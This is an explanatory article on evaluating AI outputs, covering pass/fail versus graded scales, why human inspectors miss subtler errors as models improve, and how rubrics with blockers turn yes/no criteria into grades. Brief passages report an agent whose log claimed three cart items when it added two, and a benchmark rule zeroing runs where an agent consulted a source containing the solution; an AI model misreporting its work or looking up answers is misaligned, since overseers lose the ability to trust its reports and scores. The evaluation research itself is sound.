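Jacob Cohen calculated the loss from this kind of simplification in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983). In a simple model, every output has a quality score Q, and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A grader gives a yes whenever Q is above some threshold. The verdict V is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and p is the pass rate.

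The variance of V is p(1 − p). The covariance of Q and V, which measures how far they move together, turns out to equal h, the height of the bell curve at the threshold. Dividing h by the two standard deviations, 1 and √(p(1 − p)), gives the correlation between quality and verdict. Its square is the share of the variation in quality that the verdict captures:

share kept = h² / (p(1 − p))

| Pass rate | h | Share kept | Outputs needed, relative to exact scores |
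|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 0.175 | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 97% | 0.068 | 16% | 6.3 times |

The last column applies to detecting a small shift in average quality. Comparing pass rates of 95% and 97% required 1,500 outputs per model, but would require only about 280 if graders could record exact quality scores and both models' scores had the same spread. For 50% and 70%, the number falls only from 90 to 57. A pass/fail threshold therefore increases the required sample much more when a model nearly always passes than when it fails half the time.

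These figures assume that quality roughly follows a bell curve and that the relationship being measured is more like a slope than a step. Cohen thought that the loss in real data would usually be a little smaller than the formula implies, and that a threshold can even help when the relationship is closer to a step. For example, if a bakery's order calls for seven candles, a cake with six doesn't meet it, so a yes/no verdict on the count may discard nothing that the bakery cares about.

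The other assumption is that the grader makes no errors. If the quality scores are noisy, applying a threshold to them loses the same share of information, in addition to what the noise has already removed.

Some direct evidence suggests that outputs that pass still differ in useful ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took tasks that the three best models of an earlier period had all solved, and used only the correct solutions of 16 newer models to predict how good each was on harder tasks. Predictions based on a model judge's pairwise comparisons of these solutions had less than a fifth of the squared error that came from assuming every newer model was as good as the average earlier one. But the judge read each model's whole record of work, and hiding the reasoning raised the error to between three and four times its previous level in three of the four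 subject areas, so someone who sees only the finished output might learn much less. The method also failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten further tests in mathematics and science, one for each subject in each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026.

In the same study, a judge also scored one solution at a time, and this was not significantly better than the simple assumption. A good score could preserve as much as Cohen's arithmetic shows, but only if the grader can produce one.

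### Would a five-point scale be better?

Hamel Husain, a machine-learning engineer, thinks most teams should stay with pass or fail. In AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), he argues that raters interpret neighbouring points on a scale differently, so one person's 3 is another's 4. He adds that raters waste time on distinctions nobody has defined, and that they choose the middle of the scale when they're unsure, whereas a yes or no makes them decide. To track gradual progress, he suggests several small yes/no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears.

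Husain also claims that graded scales need larger samples, which is the opposite of Cohen's result. He offers no data for this, but he could be right in some cases. If a rater forms an impression of an output and reports it as a yes or no instead of a number, the verdict is a coarser report of the same impression, and Cohen's loss applies in full. But if having to define "acceptable" gives the rater a clearer question to answer, the verdict may contain less noise than the number would, which could make up for the loss.

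The table above gives a rough break-even point between a scale and a yes/no verdict. A scale's reliability, meaning the share of variation in its ratings that reflects real differences in quality, can be compared directly with a verdict's "share kept". At a 50% pass rate, an error-free verdict beats any scale with a reliability below 0.64. To match the verdict, a scale needs a reliability of only 0.34 at a 90% pass rate and 0.16 at 97%.

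In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers averaged the human ratings and the model ratings separately for each item, then measured agreement between the two averages with the intraclass correlation. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

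This is sometimes a reason to prefer 0–5 to 0–10, but it doesn't refute Husain, because Li and colleagues didn't test a yes/no question. Their raters could also use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers more than it compared coarse grading with fine. The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is small for 150 items, and it came first on only four of the six benchmarks. On summaries, agreement between people and models was 0.582 even on the 0–5 scale.

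Husain's complaint is about individual raters, and averaging over twelve people hides most of their differences. For summaries on the 0–5 scale, the average of the twelve had a reliability of 0.930, which implies about 0.53 for one person by the standard formula for averaging raters. If half the summaries pass, the figure for a clear, error-free yes or no is 0.64, so it would be more informative than one person's rating, and Husain would be right. If 90% pass, that figure falls to 0.34, and the rating would be more informative. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from 25 summaries, and raters may find it harder to tell summaries apart when all of them are good.

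More points on the scale don't necessarily help. In *PersistBench* (2026), three model judges graded 30 samples, and all three gave the same grade 40% of the time on a five-point scale and 13.3% of the time on a ten-point scale. Part of that drop is automatic, since even judges choosing at random would agree less often with more grades available. With neighbouring grades grouped together, agreement was 70% on the five-point scale and 63.3% on the ten-point scale, a much smaller difference.

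Three grades are a good compromise between two and ten. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studied model judges whose verdicts serve as rewards in training, and recommends at least three grades, such as "fully met", "partially met" and "not met". Under Cohen's assumptions, a third grade is especially useful when most outputs pass. If 90% pass, and the grader marks the best 50% of all outputs "good" and the remaining passes "acceptable", the share of information kept rises from 34% to 75%.

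The Remote Labor Index's evaluators already use three grades, and the automation rate combines the top two. Reporting those two separately would take no extra inspection time. Other testers who add a grade will need to write down how "good" differs from "acceptable", or their raters will disagree about it, as Husain describes.

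## Why do people miss more errors as outputs improve?

If an inspector misses a larger share of bad outputs as a model improves, the reported failure rate overstates the improvement. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are bad and the inspector catches 80% of them. The reported failure rate is 16%, and 4 bad outputs in every 100 get through. A newer model produces only 2% bad outputs, but its mistakes are harder to spot and the inspector catches just 40% of them. The reported failure rate is now 0.8%, and only 1.2 bad outputs in every 100 get through. The reported rate has fallen twentyfold, although the true rate fell only tenfold.

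Those catch rates are invented, but there are several reasons to expect real ones to fall. The best test would follow the same inspectors through several generations of models. Most of the evidence comes instead from experiments that counted how many known errors people found in the work they were given. This evidence supports some of the reasons better than others.

People can easily confuse whether a machine made an output with whether the output is correct. Once they can only guess whether a machine made it, their answers carry no information about its quality. The output can still be right or wrong. If it says a team approved the marketing budget, for example, the team either did or didn't, but the person checking may not find out which.

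### Was this made by a machine?

When image models drew hands with six fingers, people could identify generated images by their faults, so researchers could use people's mistakes as a measure of quality. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a standard test. Each evaluator labelled 50 real and 50 generated images as real or fake. The score is the percentage of wrong answers, so 50% is equivalent to random guessing. A run with 30 evaluators cost $60, and the task took ten minutes.

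StyleGAN, the best face generator tested, scored 27.6% on portraits 1,024 pixels wide and 50.7% on portraits 64 pixels wide. So the test had already saturated for small portraits in 2019. Making fakes look more like real photographs can't raise the score above 50%, although it can go higher if people find the fakes more convincing than the photographs.

Text reached the same point two years later. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 people five short passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. People who saw text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw text from its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time but were about as confident. The researchers also labelled the reasons people gave in 150 of the GPT-3 responses. Form, such as spelling and style, accounted for 47%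 of the labels and content for 25%. Some people took spelling errors as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. The best of three brief training methods raised accuracy to 55%.

Results for recent images vary widely. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people distinguished AI-generated pictures of men and women from real ones with 54% accuracy, taking an average of 7.3 seconds per image. But 1,664 people scored 85.2% in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which used portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025. Pavão hand-picked the most convincing of several attempts, which probably explains part of the gap. Kim and Kim's collection also had two generated portraits for every photograph, so always answering "AI" would score 67% on the whole collection. Among people using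 phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age.

The choice of generator can matter even more. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 laypeople photographs typical of consumer disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, mixed with imitations from six image models. People detected 93% of the imitations from the easiest model, but only 48.5% and 51.0% of those from the two hardest. They could still tell these last two sets from genuine photographs a little, since they called only 35.8% of the genuine ones fake. Tan and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic in calling the two lowest detection rates indistinguishable from chance.

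Looking longer may or may not help. Pavão's participants did better on images they viewed for longer, but Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers to 60.6% for the slowest. People probably spend longer on images they find hard to judge, which would hide any benefit of careful inspection.

Groups may do better than individuals. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members debate whether pictures, videos and recordings are real. On 285 posts with a known answer, the overall view in the comments was right 72.3% of the time. This can't be fairly compared with Pavão's 54%, because the material was different and the forum attracts enthusiasts. But discussion plausibly helps, because one member who finds the original photograph can settle the matter for everyone.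 Only 4% of individual comments that gave reasons tried to trace an item to its source, but this kind of evidence was 4.3 times as common in the forum's automatic summaries. Members also tended to be too suspicious, wrongly calling 55 real posts AI while missing 24 generated ones, and their false accusations became more likely over the year.

This skill would not help a reader find the false sentence about the budget in the summary of the product-launch meeting, because a tired colleague could have written the same sentence.

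### From spelling mistakes to false claims

Readers notice a misspelt word without trying, but a false claim in a well-written sentence looks just like a true one. Clark and colleagues warned that fluent models' errors were increasingly false claims like these, while hurried readers judge fluency because it is easiest to judge.

The same change has happened in software. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but was wrong, for instance because it failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks (39%). They readily identified defects that made the checks fail.

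People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. People averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer the successful inspections took.

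Smaller mistakes are also harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If better models make smaller mistakes, equally careful reviewers will catch a smaller share of them.

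Human review can be very effective when errors are obvious. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People may have caught so many because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense.

### Too much to read

People give better models longer tasks, and longer outputs take proportionally longer to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, laypeople used web searches to check single sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They checked about 25 sentences an hour, and their individual verdicts were right only 75.1% of the time. At that pace, one person would need two hours to check a 50-sentence report. Few people will spend that long on a report that a model wrote in a minute, so most check a few sentences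 and skim the rest.

There is even more to check in an agent's work, because the errors may be in the steps it took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser and describes each action in a log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when it had added only two. Participants found the logs wordy and repetitive. In a later study with summaries of the agent's work, people who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable.

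### Nothing to look at

The launch summary also left out Tom's promise to warn the retailers. Unlike the sentence about the budget, this omission leaves the reader no text to question. *For the record* says that omissions in draft medical notes may be especially hard to identify because the clinician has to recognize what is absent.

Programs have the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, so a system may have caught more errors just by flagging more problems.

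People who know the source well do notice gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a breast surgery team tried out AI summaries of 62 patient charts and rated 84% of them highly for accuracy but 45% poorly for omitting relevant information. The team was well placed to judge because preparing for a new patient already involves going through the chart.

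Not every omission is an error, however. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 model-written drafts. When six physicians wrote notes on those six cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. Inspectors therefore have to decide what belongs in the document to count omissions, and if they decide before reading, they know what to look for.

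### Work beyond the inspector's skill

Inspectors miss some errors that they can see but don't recognize. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing Python matters more than knowing the tool.

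As models improve, fewer people are qualified to inspect their best work. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own research, had two or three mathematicians referee each proof in its second batch. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 of these proofs, and the referees had found 24 distinct errors across 13 of them. The referees' combined reports serve as the answer key, which would not include an error they all missed, so nobody can calculate from it what share of the errors the referees caught.

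Experts miss errors in their own field. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. They considered only 86 of these substantive. In a separate test, the checker found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted, so the published papers probably contained others that it missed. People wrote these papers, but there is little reason to think that reviewers would read a model's paper more closely.

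*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

### A run of good outputs

Long before generative models, psychologists studied people who watch for rare signals. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people detect fewer signals when the signals are rarer and as the watch goes on. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that checking very accurate output can cost more than checking mediocre output, because the few remaining errors are the kind inspectors tend to miss.

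Users of AI describe something similar. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The experiment gives tentative support. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came directly after one with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The failure may have put people on their guard, and one good result may have been enough to relax them. But these numbers are small, and participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who hadn't (40% against 39%), so a larger experiment is needed to test the effect.

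Doctors can also trust a system too much after a good start. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who believed that an AI system was suggesting ratings for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much the good start contributed to the drop.

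Losing interest can also be a sensible response to incentives. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a person who checks an AI system's work. The system makes an error with probability p, and the person catches an error with probability q, which rises with effort. The final output is wrong only if the system errs and the person misses it, so

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

If the system's error rate, p, is 20%, a person who catches half the errors raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. If p is 1%, the same effort raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.5%. An employer who pays for accuracy alone would then have to pay 20 times as much per percentage point to make the effort equally worthwhile. The paper proves that the required payment per point grows without limit as p approaches zero.

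### Help that raises the catch rate, and help that lowers it

A tool might help people catch errors they miss unaided. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help. They asked 162 laypeople to judge AI-generated answers to questions about science news articles, such as where a study took place, and made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only a language model's explanation.

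| Help | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Errors caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the reported averages. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of errors caught is ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6, and the three groups' accuracies were 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%. These accuracies are not significantly different, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed how badly the explanations affected error detection. The comparison puts model explanations at a disadvantage, because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that it would check the answers. For answers that listed or summarized several points, people with the full article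 were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation.

Jain and colleagues also found that evidence helped more than verdicts. They built an AI fact-checker that judged each sentence 50 times, and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave 89.3%. Letting the people see its search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised this to 91.3%. When they could also see its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong.

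Programs can also choose which answers people check. *ACT as Human* (2025) used questions about medical images, about 70% of which GPT-4o had answered correctly, and assumed that people could check about 30% of the answers. A random selection contained 85 wrong answers, while selections by various models contained 149 to 170. The reported gains in final accuracy match the assumption that people correct every error in the answers they check, which is optimistic given how many they miss elsewhere.

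Written critiques point to suspected errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than unaided people. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a model reported fewer of these than the model did alone. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people grading model-written proofs received an automatic summary of each proof's possible issues. The graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. They agreed with the model's verdicts about as often as before, so they don't seem to have been copying it, but the improvement is only self-reported.

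Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Practice may help people catch errors as much as a tool does. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though familiarity with the tasks may account for some of that. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checking tool's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate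 than working alone.

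## How does a rubric turn many yes/no answers into a grade?

To build a rubric for the product-launch meeting, a colleague can start from the vague question "Is this summary acceptable?", think of reasons to reject a summary and turn each into a question of its own:

1. Does the summary give 17 March as the new launch date?
2. Does it say that Priya will get a new packaging quote?
3. Does it give Friday as the deadline for the quote?
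4. Does it say that Tom will warn the retailers?
5. Is it shorter than 60 words?
6. Is it free of decisions that the meeting didn't make?

The colleague also needs a rule for turning six answers into one grade, and the choice of rule can change which summary comes out on top. Take two new summaries of the meeting. The full one reads:

> The launch moves to 17 March. Priya will get a new packaging quote by Friday, and Tom will warn the retailers. The team approved a 12% increase in the marketing budget.

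The short one reads:

> The launch moves to 17 March, and Tom will warn the retailers.

The full summary fails only the last question, because the team had put off the budget until next week. The short summary invents nothing, but it omits Priya's task and its deadline, so it fails two questions.

### Three rules for the same answers

The simplest rule is the share of criteria met, which gave the first launch summary three out of five:

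score = criteria met / all criteria

The full summary scores 5/6, or 83%, and the short one 4/6, or 67%.

This rule gives every question equal weight, so a requirement counts for more if the rubric splits it into several questions. Priya's task takes up two of the six questions. If a single question covered both the quote and its deadline, each summary would fail one question out of five, and they would tie at 80%.

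Something similar happens in tests with many prompts. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) grades 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. It divides a model's total number of yeses by the total number of criteria, so a conversation with 20 criteria counts twice as much as one with 10. Scoring each conversation separately and averaging the scores would avoid this.

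A second rule gives each criterion its own weight. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, works this way. Physicians wrote criteria for each question and attached points to them, positive for things a good answer does and negative for things it must avoid. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, describes a calculation in the same style. A model judge decides whether the answer matches each criterion, and then

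score = points of all matched criteria / sum of the positive points

To use this rule on the launch summaries, the colleague has to reverse the last question, so that a yes costs points.

| Criterion | Points | Full summary | Short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 17 March as the launch date | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says Priya will get a quote | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives Friday as the deadline | +2 | 2 | 0 |
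| Says Tom will warn the retailers | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Is shorter than 60 words | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports a decision the meeting didn't make | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Score, out of 14 positive points | | 6 (43%) | 9 (64%) |

The short summary now wins because it loses 5 points for leaving out Priya's task, while the full summary loses 8 for the invented approval. That seems sensible, since Priya probably remembers her own task, but somebody might spend money the team never approved. If the penalty for the invented approval were less than 5 points, the full summary would still come first, so the ranking depends on the choice of penalty.

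Even a large penalty doesn't disqualify an output. The full summary keeps 43% of the points, and in a longer rubric an equally serious mistake could have little effect on the grade if the output also earned points for thirty small merits.

The all-must-pass rule prevents this, because an output passes only if it meets every criterion. Both launch summaries fail, so the rule doesn't show which is better. Over many outputs, it can also rank two models in the opposite order from their average shares. A model that meets nine of ten criteria on every output has an average share of 90%, but none of its outputs pass. If another model meets all ten criteria on half of its outputs and only six on the rest, its average share is 80% and half of its outputs pass.

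An editor who will correct every summary anyway would probably prefer the first model. A company that sends summaries straight to clients would be better off with the second, as long as it can detect the bad half.

The choice of rule can also change how good a published result looks. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, lists a "partial" score of 89% and a "strict" score of 55% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

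### Why ten reasonable criteria can reject good work

Under the all-must-pass rule, small error rates multiply. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the grader wrongly answers no to each one for 5% of good outputs. If these mistakes are independent, a good output gets through with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So the rubric rejects 40% of the good outputs, although no single criterion looks unreasonable. With 20 such criteria, only 36% of good outputs would pass. To pass 95% of them with ten criteria, the grader would need an error rate of no more than about 0.5% on each criterion.

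The share of good outputs that pass depends on how much the mistakes overlap, ranging from 50% if no two fall on the same output to 95% if they always coincide.

A model's own errors compound in the same way. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests image models on 800 prompts with three to ten elements each. An element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation, so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. People marked which elements each image showed correctly, and an image passed only if every element was right.

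The best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of prompts entirely right, using prompts that another model had rewritten in more detail. If errors were independent, that element accuracy would give 62% of three-element prompts and 20% of ten-element prompts entirely right. The average over all eight prompt lengths would be 38%, close to the actual 35.8%.

The agreement is less impressive when the prompts are separated by length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of elements right without rewritten prompts, and people judged 50 of its images at each length:

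| Elements in the prompt | Whole prompts right if errors were independent | Whole prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 51% | 58% |
| 5 | 43% | 42% |
| 6 | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 31% | 18% |
| 8 | 26% | 20% |
| 9 | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |

Simple multiplication predicts the pass rate well for images with up to six elements. For seven to ten elements, it predicts an average pass rate of 24%, but only 13.5% of the 200 images passed, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

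It seems more likely that each element gets harder to draw correctly as the scene fills up than that longer prompts simply contain more of the difficult elements. Gemini got 99% of objects and 91% of attributes right, but only about 70% of counts and positions. At those rates, a prompt with three objects, three attributes, two counts and two positions would still have an 18% chance of success.

Kamath and colleagues also tried a less strict way of combining elements in an automatic score. A model that answers questions about images estimates the probability that each element is right, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. One bad element lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. If nine elements have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.89 and the geometric mean is 0.63.

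The geometric mean separated images that people had passed from images they had failed better than several existing automatic scores did. But 0.63 is still a high score for a picture with a definite mistake. Gemini averaged 44.6% on this measure, while people passed only 31.0% of its images, so the geometric mean is better for ranking images than for estimating the pass rate.

### Blockers first, points afterwards

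A rubric can treat essential requirements differently from those that are merely nice to have. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming test that does this, made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its 150 tasks come from open-source software projects, whose maintainers wrote the criteria and labelled some of them "blockers", meaning that they would reject a change that failed one. Blockers include correct behaviour and staying within the scope of the task. The remaining criteria cover qualities such as readability and style.

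If a solution fails any blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric that it meets. If a similar rule made inventing a decision a blocker, the full launch summary would score zero and the short one would still score 64%.

The headline score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply, though only roughly, scores of 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. They can't give exact scores because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best level of reasoning effort, which may differ between the full set and the two harder subsets.

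The choice of blockers also affects what a grade means. One task asks for a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The program's output is the same either way, but if somebody later changes the helper, the lines of one warning could end up in different places. The rubric treats this as a blocker, so the code gets a zero. A maintainer might well ask for a small correction instead of throwing the work away, so the zero means only that the code isn't ready to merge.

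A FrontierCode score also combines how often an agent's solutions clear the blockers with how many points those solutions earn. An agent could score 34% by clearing the blockers on about a third of tasks with nearly perfect code, or on half of them with code that earns two thirds of the points. Lu and colleagues therefore define a separate pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocker. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about a later revision, charts only the score. It also describes a rule that amounts to an extra blocker, under which a run gets zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution.

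Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps the rule but has 43% more blockers and requires larger code changes. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

In the new version, the gap between the best and worst of the eight models Cognition compared grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Extra blockers would widen the gap even if the tasks stayed the same. Suppose a strong agent clears any given blocker 95% of the time and a weaker one 85%. With five blockers they pass 77% and 44% of tasks, and with seven they pass 70% and 32%. But Cognition also made the tasks harder, so its results can't show how much of the change came from the blockers.

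### What makes a grader strict?

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that when a model judge rejects too much good work, the criteria usually matter far more than the quality of the judge.

One study used 12 invented cloud-computing systems with known security weaknesses and collected reports about them. In the first experiment, 24 reports were correct and 48 had one planted flaw each. A flawed report missed a weakness, made one up, put one in the wrong place or exaggerated its consequences. The judge saw a full description of the system and answered yes or no for each criterion, and a report had to meet them all to pass.

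One rubric had six hand-written criteria for each system. The other had 12 per system, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the system's description. Both rubrics rejected every flawed report, but the hand-written one passed 23 of the 24 correct reports and the model-written one passed 1.

The model-written criteria were clearly worded, but many required things that weren't part of the task. For example, some required a recommendation on how to fix the weakness, so a correct report without that advice failed.

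Changing the judge made little difference. With three Claude models of different sizes as judges, the hand-written rubric passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, and the model-written one passed 0% to 4.2%. Changing the format made little difference either. When the criteria were written as one paragraph, or each was scored from 1 to 5, the hand-written rubric still passed at least 95.8% of correct reports and the model-written one at most 8.3%.

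The judges did differ when their instructions left more to their judgment. Asgari and colleagues had them rate reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities and required full marks to pass. The smallest model passed 12.5% of correct reports and the largest 79.2%, because some judges give top marks more readily than others. When the instructions asked only whether a report was correct and didn't mention completeness, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed at least 75% of the reports that missed a weakness.

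Adding criteria to a rubric need not make it reject more correct work. With two hand-written criteria per system, the judge caught 52.1% of flawed reports. With four it caught 74.0%, and with six all of them, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. Extra criteria lower that share only if correct reports sometimes fail them. Across 12 versions of the rubrics, multiplying the criteria's separate pass rates predicted the overall pass rate for correct reports to within 2 percentage points, so wrong rejections compounded almost exactly as in the simple calculation.

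Relaxing the all-must-pass rule can prevent many wrong rejections. Another model-written rubric, with about eight criteria per system, passed only 5.6% of 36 correct reports. When Asgari and colleagues allowed one no per report, without changing any of the judge's answers, it passed 69.4%. In the imaginary rubric with ten criteria that each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, allowing one no would raise their pass rate from 60% to 91%.

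This leniency lets through flaws that break only one criterion. An improved rubric from Asgari and colleagues caught all 72 flawed reports in this larger collection, but 24 of them failed exactly one criterion, so allowing one no would have let a third of the flawed reports pass. A rule with blockers is a better compromise when the rubric's author knows which criteria are essential.

The experiment is artificial, and every judge came from the Claude family, so judges from different developers may vary more. But Asgari and colleagues found a similar problem in an existing collection of answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. A judge that gave one overall verdict passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general criteria and the all-must-pass rule, it passed only 41.2% and caught 95.0%. One criterion, which forbade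 conclusions that the source didn't directly support, rejected more than half of the faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages takes a little inference, which the human labellers had accepted.

Format did matter in this case. When the judge read the same ten criteria as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers, probably because one borderline inference no longer forced it to reject an answer.

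### When a model revises its own rubric

In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, asking a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a rubric usually made the rubric worse. The hand-written criteria passed 97.2% of the correct reports in the larger collection. After Claude Opus 5.5 revised them four times, the share fell to 5.6% in one attempt and 11.1% in another. The model had mostly added requirements for advice on fixing the weaknesses, similar to those in the rubrics it wrote from scratch.

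Having the model test its rubric in another attempt didn't help. It wrote sample reports, decided which should pass and checked whether a judge agreed. The judge agreed on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had put advice into its sample reports, so the test couldn't show that requiring advice was wrong.

A few labelled examples worked much better. The team showed Opus 36 reports, with the correct verdict for each and the verdict its rubric had given. After one revision, the rubric passed between 80.6% and 83.3% of correct reports and still caught the flawed ones. Opus had learned that advice was optional and had added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system.

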